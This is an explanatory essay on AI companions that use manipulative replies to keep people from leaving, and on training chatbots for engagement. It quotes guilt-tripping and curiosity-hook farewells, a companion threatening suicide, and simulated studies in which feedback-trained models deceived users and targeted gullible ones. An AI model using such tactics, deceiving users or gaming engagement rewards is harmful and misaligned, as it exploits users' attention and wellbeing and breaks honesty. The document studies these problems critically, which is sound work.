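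When users said goodbye, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, as were 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, put the overall share of manipulative replies at 43%. By September, the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gave 37%, and the revised paper of October 2025 gives 37.4%. The revised figure is better because it matches the counts for each app, which add up to 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from the five apps other than Flourish. Adding Flourish's 200 replies would lower the share to 31%, so including or excluding Flourish can't explain the older figure. More likely, the researchers changed which replies they counted as manipulative. The revised paper's closing discussion still describes the share as "nearly half", a phrase apparently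 left over from the first version.

If people said goodbye to the five commercial apps as often as they do to Flourish, and the apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of those goodbyes, about one conversation in 23 would include such a reply.

The researchers included Flourish as a contrast. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. Its record shows that a companion can let people leave. But it is one app with a single wellness character, so the comparison can't show that the business model caused the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users write many of Character.ai's characters, and some are presumably possessive because someone wrote them that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave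 open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or from training, which can include training on engagement.

Five of the six tactics respond to the user's goodbye. In the other, the chatbot carries on as if the user had not said goodbye, perhaps through incompetence. A ban on reacting to goodbyes would still allow this, and it would also forbid a warm farewell.

### What people do with the extra minute

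Three online experiments tested how the tactics affect people. They included 3,458 US adults after exclusions, slightly more than the 3,300 reported in the abstract. Only the second and third experiments used nationally representative samples.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random: a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audited apps. They could then leave by pressing a button or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from the third experiment, in which other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

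| Reply to the goodbye | Part of the wording | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
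| Pleading | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

*For the intent-to-quit ratings, the plain reply was "Okay. That's all for now."*

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did, and the curiosity hook worked best by far. People who got the hook sent an average of 3.60 messages after saying goodbye, compared with 0.23 for those who got a plain goodbye. That is nearly 16 times as many, and the increase alone is more than 14 times the plain-goodbye average, which is the source of the widely repeated finding that engagement after a goodbye can rise 14-fold. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. The hook added 82 seconds, about three messages, and about 15 words.

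Much of the additional activity consisted of people trying to leave, though a company that counted messages would record it all as engagement. Two researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were going, and in 43% the person was polite. When a chatbot wrote that it feared being alone again, one participant reassured it that it had been "more than enough". Replies that tried to restrain the person drew the most hostility, including "Are you threatening me?"

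The plain goodbye is a weak comparison because, unlike most of the manipulative replies, it doesn't invite an answer. When a friend says they have one more thing to tell you, you usually ask what it is. A sixth reply that asked an ordinary question, such as whether the user wanted to pick up the same topic tomorrow, would have shown how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure and how much from leaving a question open.

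Questionnaires after the chat suggested that curiosity and anger kept people writing. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger was linked to more messages under all five tactics but not to more time chatting, which fits people sending a quick, angry reply and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment had no detectable effect.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, again compared the hook with a plain goodbye. Average curiosity was about 68 out of 100 after the hook and 51 after the plain goodbye, while enjoyment was about 57 in both groups. The hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

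The enjoyment result comes from asking people, after the chat was over, whether continuing had seemed fun when the reply arrived. Later messages could have changed how they remembered that moment, and nobody was asked whether they were glad to have stayed. The hook evidently didn't work by making the conversation look more enjoyable, but some people may still have liked what came next.

### The tactic that costs a company least

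A company might avoid clingy replies if they drove customers away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional companion app. Pleading raised their intent to quit by 24 points, and restraint raised it by 28. Both tactics also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think that someone should sue the company. The curiosity hook, which had kept people talking longest, did not measurably raise any of these risks.

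Companies afraid of losing customers would therefore have reason to avoid the replies that people find creepy, but not the most effective one. People rated the hook as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, but apparently not manipulative enough to make them leave. In the podcast episode *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation and suggests that regulators may want to define which barely noticeable tactics are acceptable. According to the summary of De Freitas's talk *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the hook is somewhat less effective when people suspect a manipulative motive.

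These ratings record what participants said they would do with an app none of them had used, and even the plain reply scored 46 out of 100. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may forgive more, or may stay despite resenting it. None of the experiments involved a relationship, but the Harvard Gazette reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

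### Leaving someone you have dated

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI as young adults, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, while others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

Several participants had trouble leaving. One woman decided to delete her companion after an exam, when she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion wrote that it had missed her. Another woman tried to break up with a possessive character, which threatened to kill itself if she left. She said the threat frightened her, even though she knew the character was not a real person, and put her off trying an AI relationship again. A third said only that he was tired of studying,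 and his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

One participant's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument. Her efforts to win him back quickly used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay to send more.

Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface designs that exploit people's urge to form and maintain relationships to get them to act in the product's interest and against their own. The category is older than generative AI and includes confirmshaming, in which the button for declining an offer is worded to make the user feel bad about pressing it.

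One credible account of a companion threatening suicide during a breakup is enough to show that this can happen, but a sample of 16 can't show how common such threats are. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people because they had already posted about their companions, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share. People with dull or happy relationships may have had less reason to come forward.

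The interviews are also weak evidence of what companies intended, although Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as designed to hold on to their users. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. A company is still responsible for what it allows on its platform, but preventing such replies may require different changes from stopping the company's own retention tactics.

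Participants in the study described companions that ended every turn with another question, whether the user was absorbed or half asleep. This behavior did not depend on the user's attention, but it may prolong more conversations than any reply to a goodbye.

Larger chat records give some idea of which messages are associated with long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers people who, in some cases, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. The researchers used the content of each message to predict how many more would follow in the conversation, adjusting for how far along it was. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.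 But a person who is falling in love is likely to write romantic messages and to keep talking, so these results don't show that the messages themselves prolonged the conversations.

### Messages to people who have gone quiet

A re-engagement move is a message or action meant to regain a person's fading or lost attention. Once the person has closed the app, the move usually has to reach them as a notification.

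One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a Character.AI user, was visiting the city where her human boyfriend lived when her companion sent her "Hey, where are you?" She disliked its further notifications, in which it asked why she was with someone else and said it "could be better". Another participant suspected her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat. She also thought he might feel alive only while they were talking, and might need company more than she did.

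Guilt could make such messages effective. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about abandoning a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. It also cites reports of companions that responded by saying they were hurt or afraid. De Freitas and colleagues detected no effect of guilt in their experiment, but their participants had interacted with Jessie for only 15 minutes.

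A companion could also end the relationship in a way that is easier on the user. The same paper gives the example of the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet from the 1990s that needed regular care. Some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved out, which let the owner stop without feeling responsible for a death.

Other businesses used emotional notifications before AI companions did. Chen and Hiniker recall dating services that sent teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. One company, Match Group, came under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising. An investigator can check whether anyone liked the user, but a companion's claim to miss someone is harder to disprove. A language model can also write a different message for each absent user, based on what that user has confided.

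The accounts from users do not show how often companion apps send these messages, how long the apps wait first, or how many people return because of them. The companies are in a good position to find out, since they can compare their notification records with later visits. They could also withhold the messages from a random group of users and see how many return anyway.

### Does longer use harm people?

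Delaying someone by 82 seconds matters little if time with a companion does them good, but more if it feeds a harmful habit. Studies of companions and well-being have found both benefits and harms.

De Freitas and colleagues became interested in goodbyes after finding that companions can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In part of that earlier work, people talked to a GPT-4 companion in daily 15-minute sessions for a week. Several other studies have linked companions with less loneliness or more emotional support. Others have linked them with greater loneliness and less contact with people.

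*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. People who scored high on these measures in the first survey tended to score high in the second. Those with higher scores in the second survey had slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being in the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link.

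The associations were small. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average at the start would score about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later through continued use. That is less than half a point on a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Use at the start did not significantly predict later well-being apart from this indirect path.

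It is also unclear what caused what. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Using a companion may have reduced the time people spent with friends, but people whose friends moved away during the year could also have become unhappier and turned to a companion. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier doesn't rule this out. Also, 63% of the original group did not complete the second survey, so those who did may not represent the whole group.

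A randomized trial can separate these explanations because chance, not loneliness, decides who uses the companion. Chen and Hiniker cite one such trial, by Jiang and colleagues in 2026, which found that for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. At least for those groups, the trial is better evidence of crowding out than the survey.

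Talking to an AI companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week may ease loneliness, but doing so for hours a day for a year may replace evenings with friends. It is therefore a mistake to treat all extra use as harmful. It is also a mistake to cite the loneliness studies in defense of a chatbot that tries to keep users talking after they say goodbye, because those studies tested the effect of having a companion to talk to, and a companion that said goodbye politely could offer the same comfort.

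The harm from the tactics themselves is still largely unmeasured. De Freitas and colleagues list long-term repeated exposure as a question for future research. A good trial would give one group a companion that accepts every goodbye and another the same companion with curiosity hooks, then compare their sleep, time with friends and well-being after several months. It would also need to include younger users. All the participants in the goodbye experiments were adults, but Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion.

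## What happens when a model is trained on how long people stay?

A model trained on how long people stay learns to repeat whatever kept earlier users writing, whether that was a good answer, a provocation or a declaration of love. Nobody has to write a rule telling it to hold attention. Some of the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded may have arisen this way.

### How a conversation log becomes a reward

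The method needs only records that most chatbot companies already keep:

1. The company logs each conversation, including whether the user wrote back after each reply.
2. It labels the replies. Under the simplest rule, a reply is good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended there.
3. It fits a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and a candidate reply and estimates how likely that reply is to earn a good label.
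4. It uses the scores. The chatbot can draft several replies and send the one with the highest score, or the company can adjust the chatbot's weights so that it writes high-scoring replies in the first place.

Attention data is needed only for the labels. Once trained, the reward model can score a draft from the text alone, without any data on whether the current user is bored or about to leave. If earlier users tended to write back after a cliffhanger, drafts with cliffhangers score higher and everyone gets more of them. The code contains a rule for labeling data but no instruction to keep people talking.

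The labels are crude because the rule marks an answer as bad if the person got what they needed and closed the app, and as good if the person wrote back to complain. Logs also contain better evidence of what people want, such as the feedback users write in their own words during a conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to train models on this feedback and reports clear improvements over strong baselines. A model can therefore learn from real users without being rewarded for keeping them.

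### Longer chats and returning users

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published an early and unusually open account of the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then fitted reward models to records of users' chats and used them to choose replies, without changing the chatbot's own weights. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

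In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, adding a reward model to a chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer. It also raised retention, the share of new users who come back after a given time, by more than 30%. The two figures are for different versions of the chatbot. A 30-day test compared three reward models, two of which used clicks on the button for requesting a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
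|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that predicted only whether people would write back produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to avoid replies that only make conversations longer.

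Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot because they enjoy it. Their tests measured use, and the results in the table don't show whether the extra time did anyone good. They also don't show that the method makes a chatbot clingy. In the later audit of how apps reply to goodbyes, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps, though it may have changed its methods by then.

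### Different signals, different side effects

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested how much the choice of signal matters. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. They trained a separate model to predict each signal, then used that model to choose among 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for unwanted behavior.

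| Signal used to choose replies | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| The user replied | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

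Choosing replies by whether people had written back did not improve them in the crowdworkers' judgment, and it raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that a controversial remark may provoke the user into responding one more time. Choosing replies by joy had the opposite effect and halved the share of controversial ones. The percentages appear to be based on about 200 replies per version, so the increase amounts to only about 15 replies, and chance may explain part of it.

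All three signals in the table produced more questions. Asking a question is an easy way to get a reply, which may help explain why some of Chen and Hiniker's participants had companions that ended every turn with a question.

A later Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained the chatbot itself using "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. A heart shows approval more than attention, but the researchers chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. They combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

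With the largest weight on hearts, the share of replies that received a heart rose by 28%, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1.28 in 1,000. The chatbot also became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4% with a moderate weight on hearts and by 16% with the largest. Its safety score fell too, although the paper's introduction describes both helpfulness and safety as maintained.

As a side effect, the chatbot began to say goodbye too early. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every reply. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had picked hearts as a training signal partly because they were linked with retention, but people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the reward model gave high scores to farewells.

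Meta has also optimized the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The main reward came from annotators' rankings of how engaging the replies were. Meta also selected training examples with the help of a model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions released to the public from August 2024 to April 2025 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how many people use the characters on a given day, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much those people use them.

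The other version shows the effect of optimizing too hard for the reward model's score. The reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and emoji use jumped. The team now tries to keep that win rate below 65%. This limit catches replies that score well without holding people's attention, but not replies that hold it for a bad reason. Protecting users from those depends on Meta's separate safety checks.

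### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Averages over all users can hide what a model does to a few of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. A chatbot talked to users played by another language model, which then gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on that feedback and repeated the process until its scores stopped rising.

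When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users their ticket was booked, because they reacted badly to hearing about an error.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in these users and gave the others suitable advice. It scored best by telling the two groups apart, which it could do even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

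Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

The reward in these simulations was satisfaction, so they don't directly show what training on time spent would do, but the same logic would apply. If time were the reward, a model could earn the most by recognizing people who find it hard to stop, perhaps from late-night messages or mentions of being alone.

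The main weakness is that the researchers decided how the vulnerable 2% would respond. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. In early trials with up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much further.

Later experiments with real people fill part of this gap. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes one in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If manipulated users are satisfied, a developer can't detect the manipulation from their ratings. But *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* also cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. We therefore can't infer from the simulations how many real users would fall for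 the tactics. Neither experiment tested whether a model trained on real people's feedback learns to single out the vulnerable ones.

### Could training on length produce romance?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* links romantic messages to longer conversations. Training on length could teach a model to send such messages habitually. The simple labeling rule marks four of the five replies in a short conversation as good, or 80%, but 49 of the 50 in a long one, or 98%. Any kind of reply that appears mostly in long conversations will therefore be labeled good more often, whether or not it made them long.

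A reply can therefore score higher for a trait that correlates with engagement but doesn't increase it. If romance accompanies long conversations without causing them, more romantic replies won't make conversations longer, and a live comparison between the old and new chatbots will show no gain. Companies that run such comparisons before each release will tend to keep the habits that make people stay longer, although a habit with no effect can remain if it was introduced alongside an effective one.

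The study doesn't show that any of this happened. Its logs come from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did, many of them from a support group, and they contain no information about how the companies trained their models. Users also often influenced the tone of the conversation. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. A model that had learned to return affection from novels and films might do this without being rewarded for longer conversations.

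A developer could test the explanation by training two copies of a model on the same conversations, rewarding only one for longer conversations, and comparing how often each responds romantically to the same messages.

### Seventeen minutes in the log

Suppose someone spends ten minutes with a chatbot. Each minute is worth 1 unit to them, and they could have spent it on something else worth 0.5 units, so their net benefit is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 units. The company then trains the chatbot to lengthen sessions, and the person stays seven minutes longer, but each extra minute is worth only 0.1 units. The extra time changes their net benefit by 7 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −2.8 units, so a session that is 70% longer leaves them with 2.2 units, less than half the original benefit.

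If the company had instead improved the chatbot so that each of the 17 minutes was worth 1 unit, the net benefit would have been 8.5, but the logged time would have been the same.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this problem into a general model of online platforms. They treat a user as two decision-makers, one that acts on impulse and one that weighs up whether continuing is worthwhile. After each item, such as a post or a video, an impulse may carry the person on to the next before they have thought about it. The model has four quantities:

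- v is the average value of an item while the person still gets something out of the session.
- W is the value of what they could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that they still want more on reflection.
- p is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to take another, which the paper calls moreishness.

The person enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, and impulse then carries them through another p/(1 − p) items that are worth nothing to them. This gives

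expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 1, W = 0.5 and q = 0.9, a person without impulses stays for ten items and gains 5 units, as in the example. Raising p to 0.875 adds seven items and cuts the benefit to 1.5, which is lower than 2.2 because the extra items now have no value. When p is about 0.91, the session reaches 20 items and the benefit is zero. If p rises further, the person does better by never opening the app, and use drops to zero.

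If a company gradually made its product more moreish, engagement would double and then collapse as the user went "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user gains nothing. But if more tempting items are also more valuable, some increase in moreishness can help people before it starts to hurt them.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy but goes wrong by treating use as evidence of what they want, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. The model may also be too optimistic in assuming that users can estimate their overall benefit and will stay away once it turns negative. Someone attached to a companion may find leaving painful, and the company might never see the drop in use that should warn it.

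### What companies say and how they earn

OpenAI denies training its models to keep people longer. "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT," the company wrote in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*. The article reports that OpenAI now prioritizes satisfaction, completed tasks and usefulness. Meta's paper on its AI characters, by contrast, states that engagement is the goal.

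A company can keep a promise about time spent and still train a model to please people in ways that bring them back. The position paper *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI had to roll back overly flattering updates, and attributes such failures to optimizing for short-term approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It argues that developers have little incentive to curb flattery because flattery drives engagement. Recognizing the flattery may not protect users, since participants in the focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) who recognized it still felt drawn in.

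Advertising strengthens the incentive to prolong use. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). ChatGPT now carries ads. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that they help pay for its Free and Go tiers, and that people can avoid them by buying a more expensive plan or accepting a lower daily allowance on the Free tier.

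The company's incentives also depend on how advertisers pay, which can be per view or per click, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Payment per view gives the company a reason to want longer conversations, which have room for more ads. Payment per click depends more on whether an ad interests the user, although The Next Web notes in *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* that this also ties revenue to engagement. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model trained to generate advertising revenue. The worry is reasonable, but the existence of ads doesn't show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way.

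Under a flat subscription, each extra message adds to the company's computing bill but brings in no more money, so the most profitable customer renews every month and writes little. The company gains nothing by prolonging a single chat, but it does gain if customers feel unable to cancel. Limits on free messages make long conversations profitable again, because heavy users have to pay to keep writing.

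### When coming back is a good sign

People also return to things that help them, and a mental-health chatbot can't do much for someone who leaves after one conversation. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) make this argument about Ash, a support chatbot from Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They cite research in which people who used Ash more had larger improvements in depression. The causation may run in either direction, since people who feel better may also be more willing to keep using it.

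The team first tested several rewards on simulated users. One was a mixture of 26 signals, which combined predicted return visits with signs of insight, appreciation, disagreement and other reactions. Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted retention almost as much as this mixture, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed fewer insights. Rewarding long messages alone produced more distress and rumination. Rewarding predicted return visits directly achieved only about half the mixture's gain. Another mixture raised predicted retention even more, but it made people disclose less, and the company released the 26-signal version instead.

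In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the new model raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Its users also expressed more insight and positive feeling, and more often reported taking constructive action. The test is better evidence than Chai's or Meta's that retention and benefit can rise together, because the researchers looked for signs of benefit as well as use.

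The evidence still has gaps. All but one of the paper's authors work for Slingshot AI, and the study used language models to rate signs of benefit in users' messages. Users also agreed with the chatbot more often, which could reflect better advice or more flattery. The trial did not measure depression, so it can't show whether the people who kept coming back were getting better.

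## What separates serving a user from extracting engagement?

Engagement extraction means using knowledge of a person's attention to get them to use a product more than serves their own aims. A company can't identify it from usage records alone, because the records look the same whether a person who keeps returning to a chatbot is improving or only growing attached to it. Judging a design therefore requires a standard other than use. The definition above is hard to apply, because people's aims differ and a designer rarely knows them.

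Philosophers have worked for decades on a closely related problem: how manipulation differs from ordinary influence. They still disagree, but the debate suggests several tests, including whether the influence is hidden, whether it exploits weaknesses in reasoning, whether its source cares about giving the person good reasons, whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and whose goal it serves.

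### Influence that people don't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about why they chose as they did. Rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves no reasonable alternative, usually happen in the open.

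The definition works well when a company uses attention signals in secret. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. As Susser and colleagues note, Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. A teenager who saw an ad at such a moment could not know why it appeared then. Secrecy alone does not meet the definition, though. Pepper, the robot that turned a page when people looked up at its face, influenced them without their noticing but exploited no weakness.

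A companion that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" poses a problem for the test, because nothing about the plea is hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip someone have usually tried to do it covertly and failed. Once the target sees what is happening, they can take the pressure into account, as they do with every other influence.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk answers with cases of people who see the influence clearly and give in anyway. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who opposes his daughter's trip to New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels it. In another, an online marketing expert starts seeing ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

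Klenk also points out an awkward consequence of the view that influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. Whether a company has manipulated its customers would then depend partly on how alert they are. The easiest remedy would be to educate the customers, and an AI companion could keep pleading with its users as long as they all understood why it was doing so.

### One covert chatbot, one open argument

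Hidden influence worries people partly because they assume it is powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that assumption in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

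Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the real effect on that question may be zero. The open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a finer scale made from three questions, the covert argument produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation a shift of 0.36.

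This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the two groups also received very different amounts of argument. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people it reached, still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to give two groups the same argument at the same length and tell only one of them its purpose.

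The experiment shows that people can recognize persuasion and still change their minds. Participants rated the open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that chatted about autumn, yet it still shifted their views. Similarly, a notice that a companion will try to keep people talking would disclose its influence but might not weaken it. This doesn't refute Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation by how it works, not by how strongly it influences people.

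Covert attempts to hold attention might still work. Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect they found partly to a lack of openings, since few everyday conversations lead naturally to basic income. But a chatbot designed to prolong conversations has an opening whenever the user loses interest or says goodbye.

On average, users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and said they were less inclined to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the control group, so a company that looked only at use during those eight weeks would have seen no sign of a problem.

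### Weaknesses in reasoning

Another approach is to judge an influence by its effect on a person's thinking, whether or not they notice it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses several versions. In the most literal, manipulation bypasses reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Hardly anything a chatbot writes would meet that standard, because someone who replies to a pleading companion chatbot has at least thought about what to write.

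A definition of manipulation that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for a job interview, and the beep in a car that makes a drowsy driver look up.

A more useful version concerns influence that makes a person's thinking worse. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. People also fall short of a standard for attention when they focus too much on something that matters little to their decision. The curiosity hook "I want to say one more thing" has this effect by making an unknown remark seem more important than whatever the person was leaving to do. Pleading works by making people feel guiltier than their actions warrant.

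Deciding what counts as worse thinking is difficult. Suppose a man stays up until two in the morning with an AI companion because he is lonely and enjoys it. His doctor would say he gave too little weight to sleep, and he might disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem in discussing which kind of reasons manipulation interferes with, since moral, prudential and personal reasons can conflict. The test also gives an odd result when people want their weaknesses used, as when a student asks an app to make her feel guilty so that she stops skipping revision.

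### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes a test that depends on the source of the influence instead of its target. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if both of these conditions hold:

- They use some method to get a person to do, think or feel something.
- They disregard whether the method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

A car salesman can sincerely believe that a car suits a customer and still be manipulative if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it helped the customer understand why it does.

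Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this indifference and defines it by what a system is for, so nobody has to prove what its designers intended. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos to keep people watching, regardless of whether the videos give them any reason to watch.

The test therefore suits models trained on engagement, whose clingy replies may be unplanned. If a reward model scored a reply highly only because similar replies had kept earlier users writing, the reply fails the test regardless of what the developers intended.

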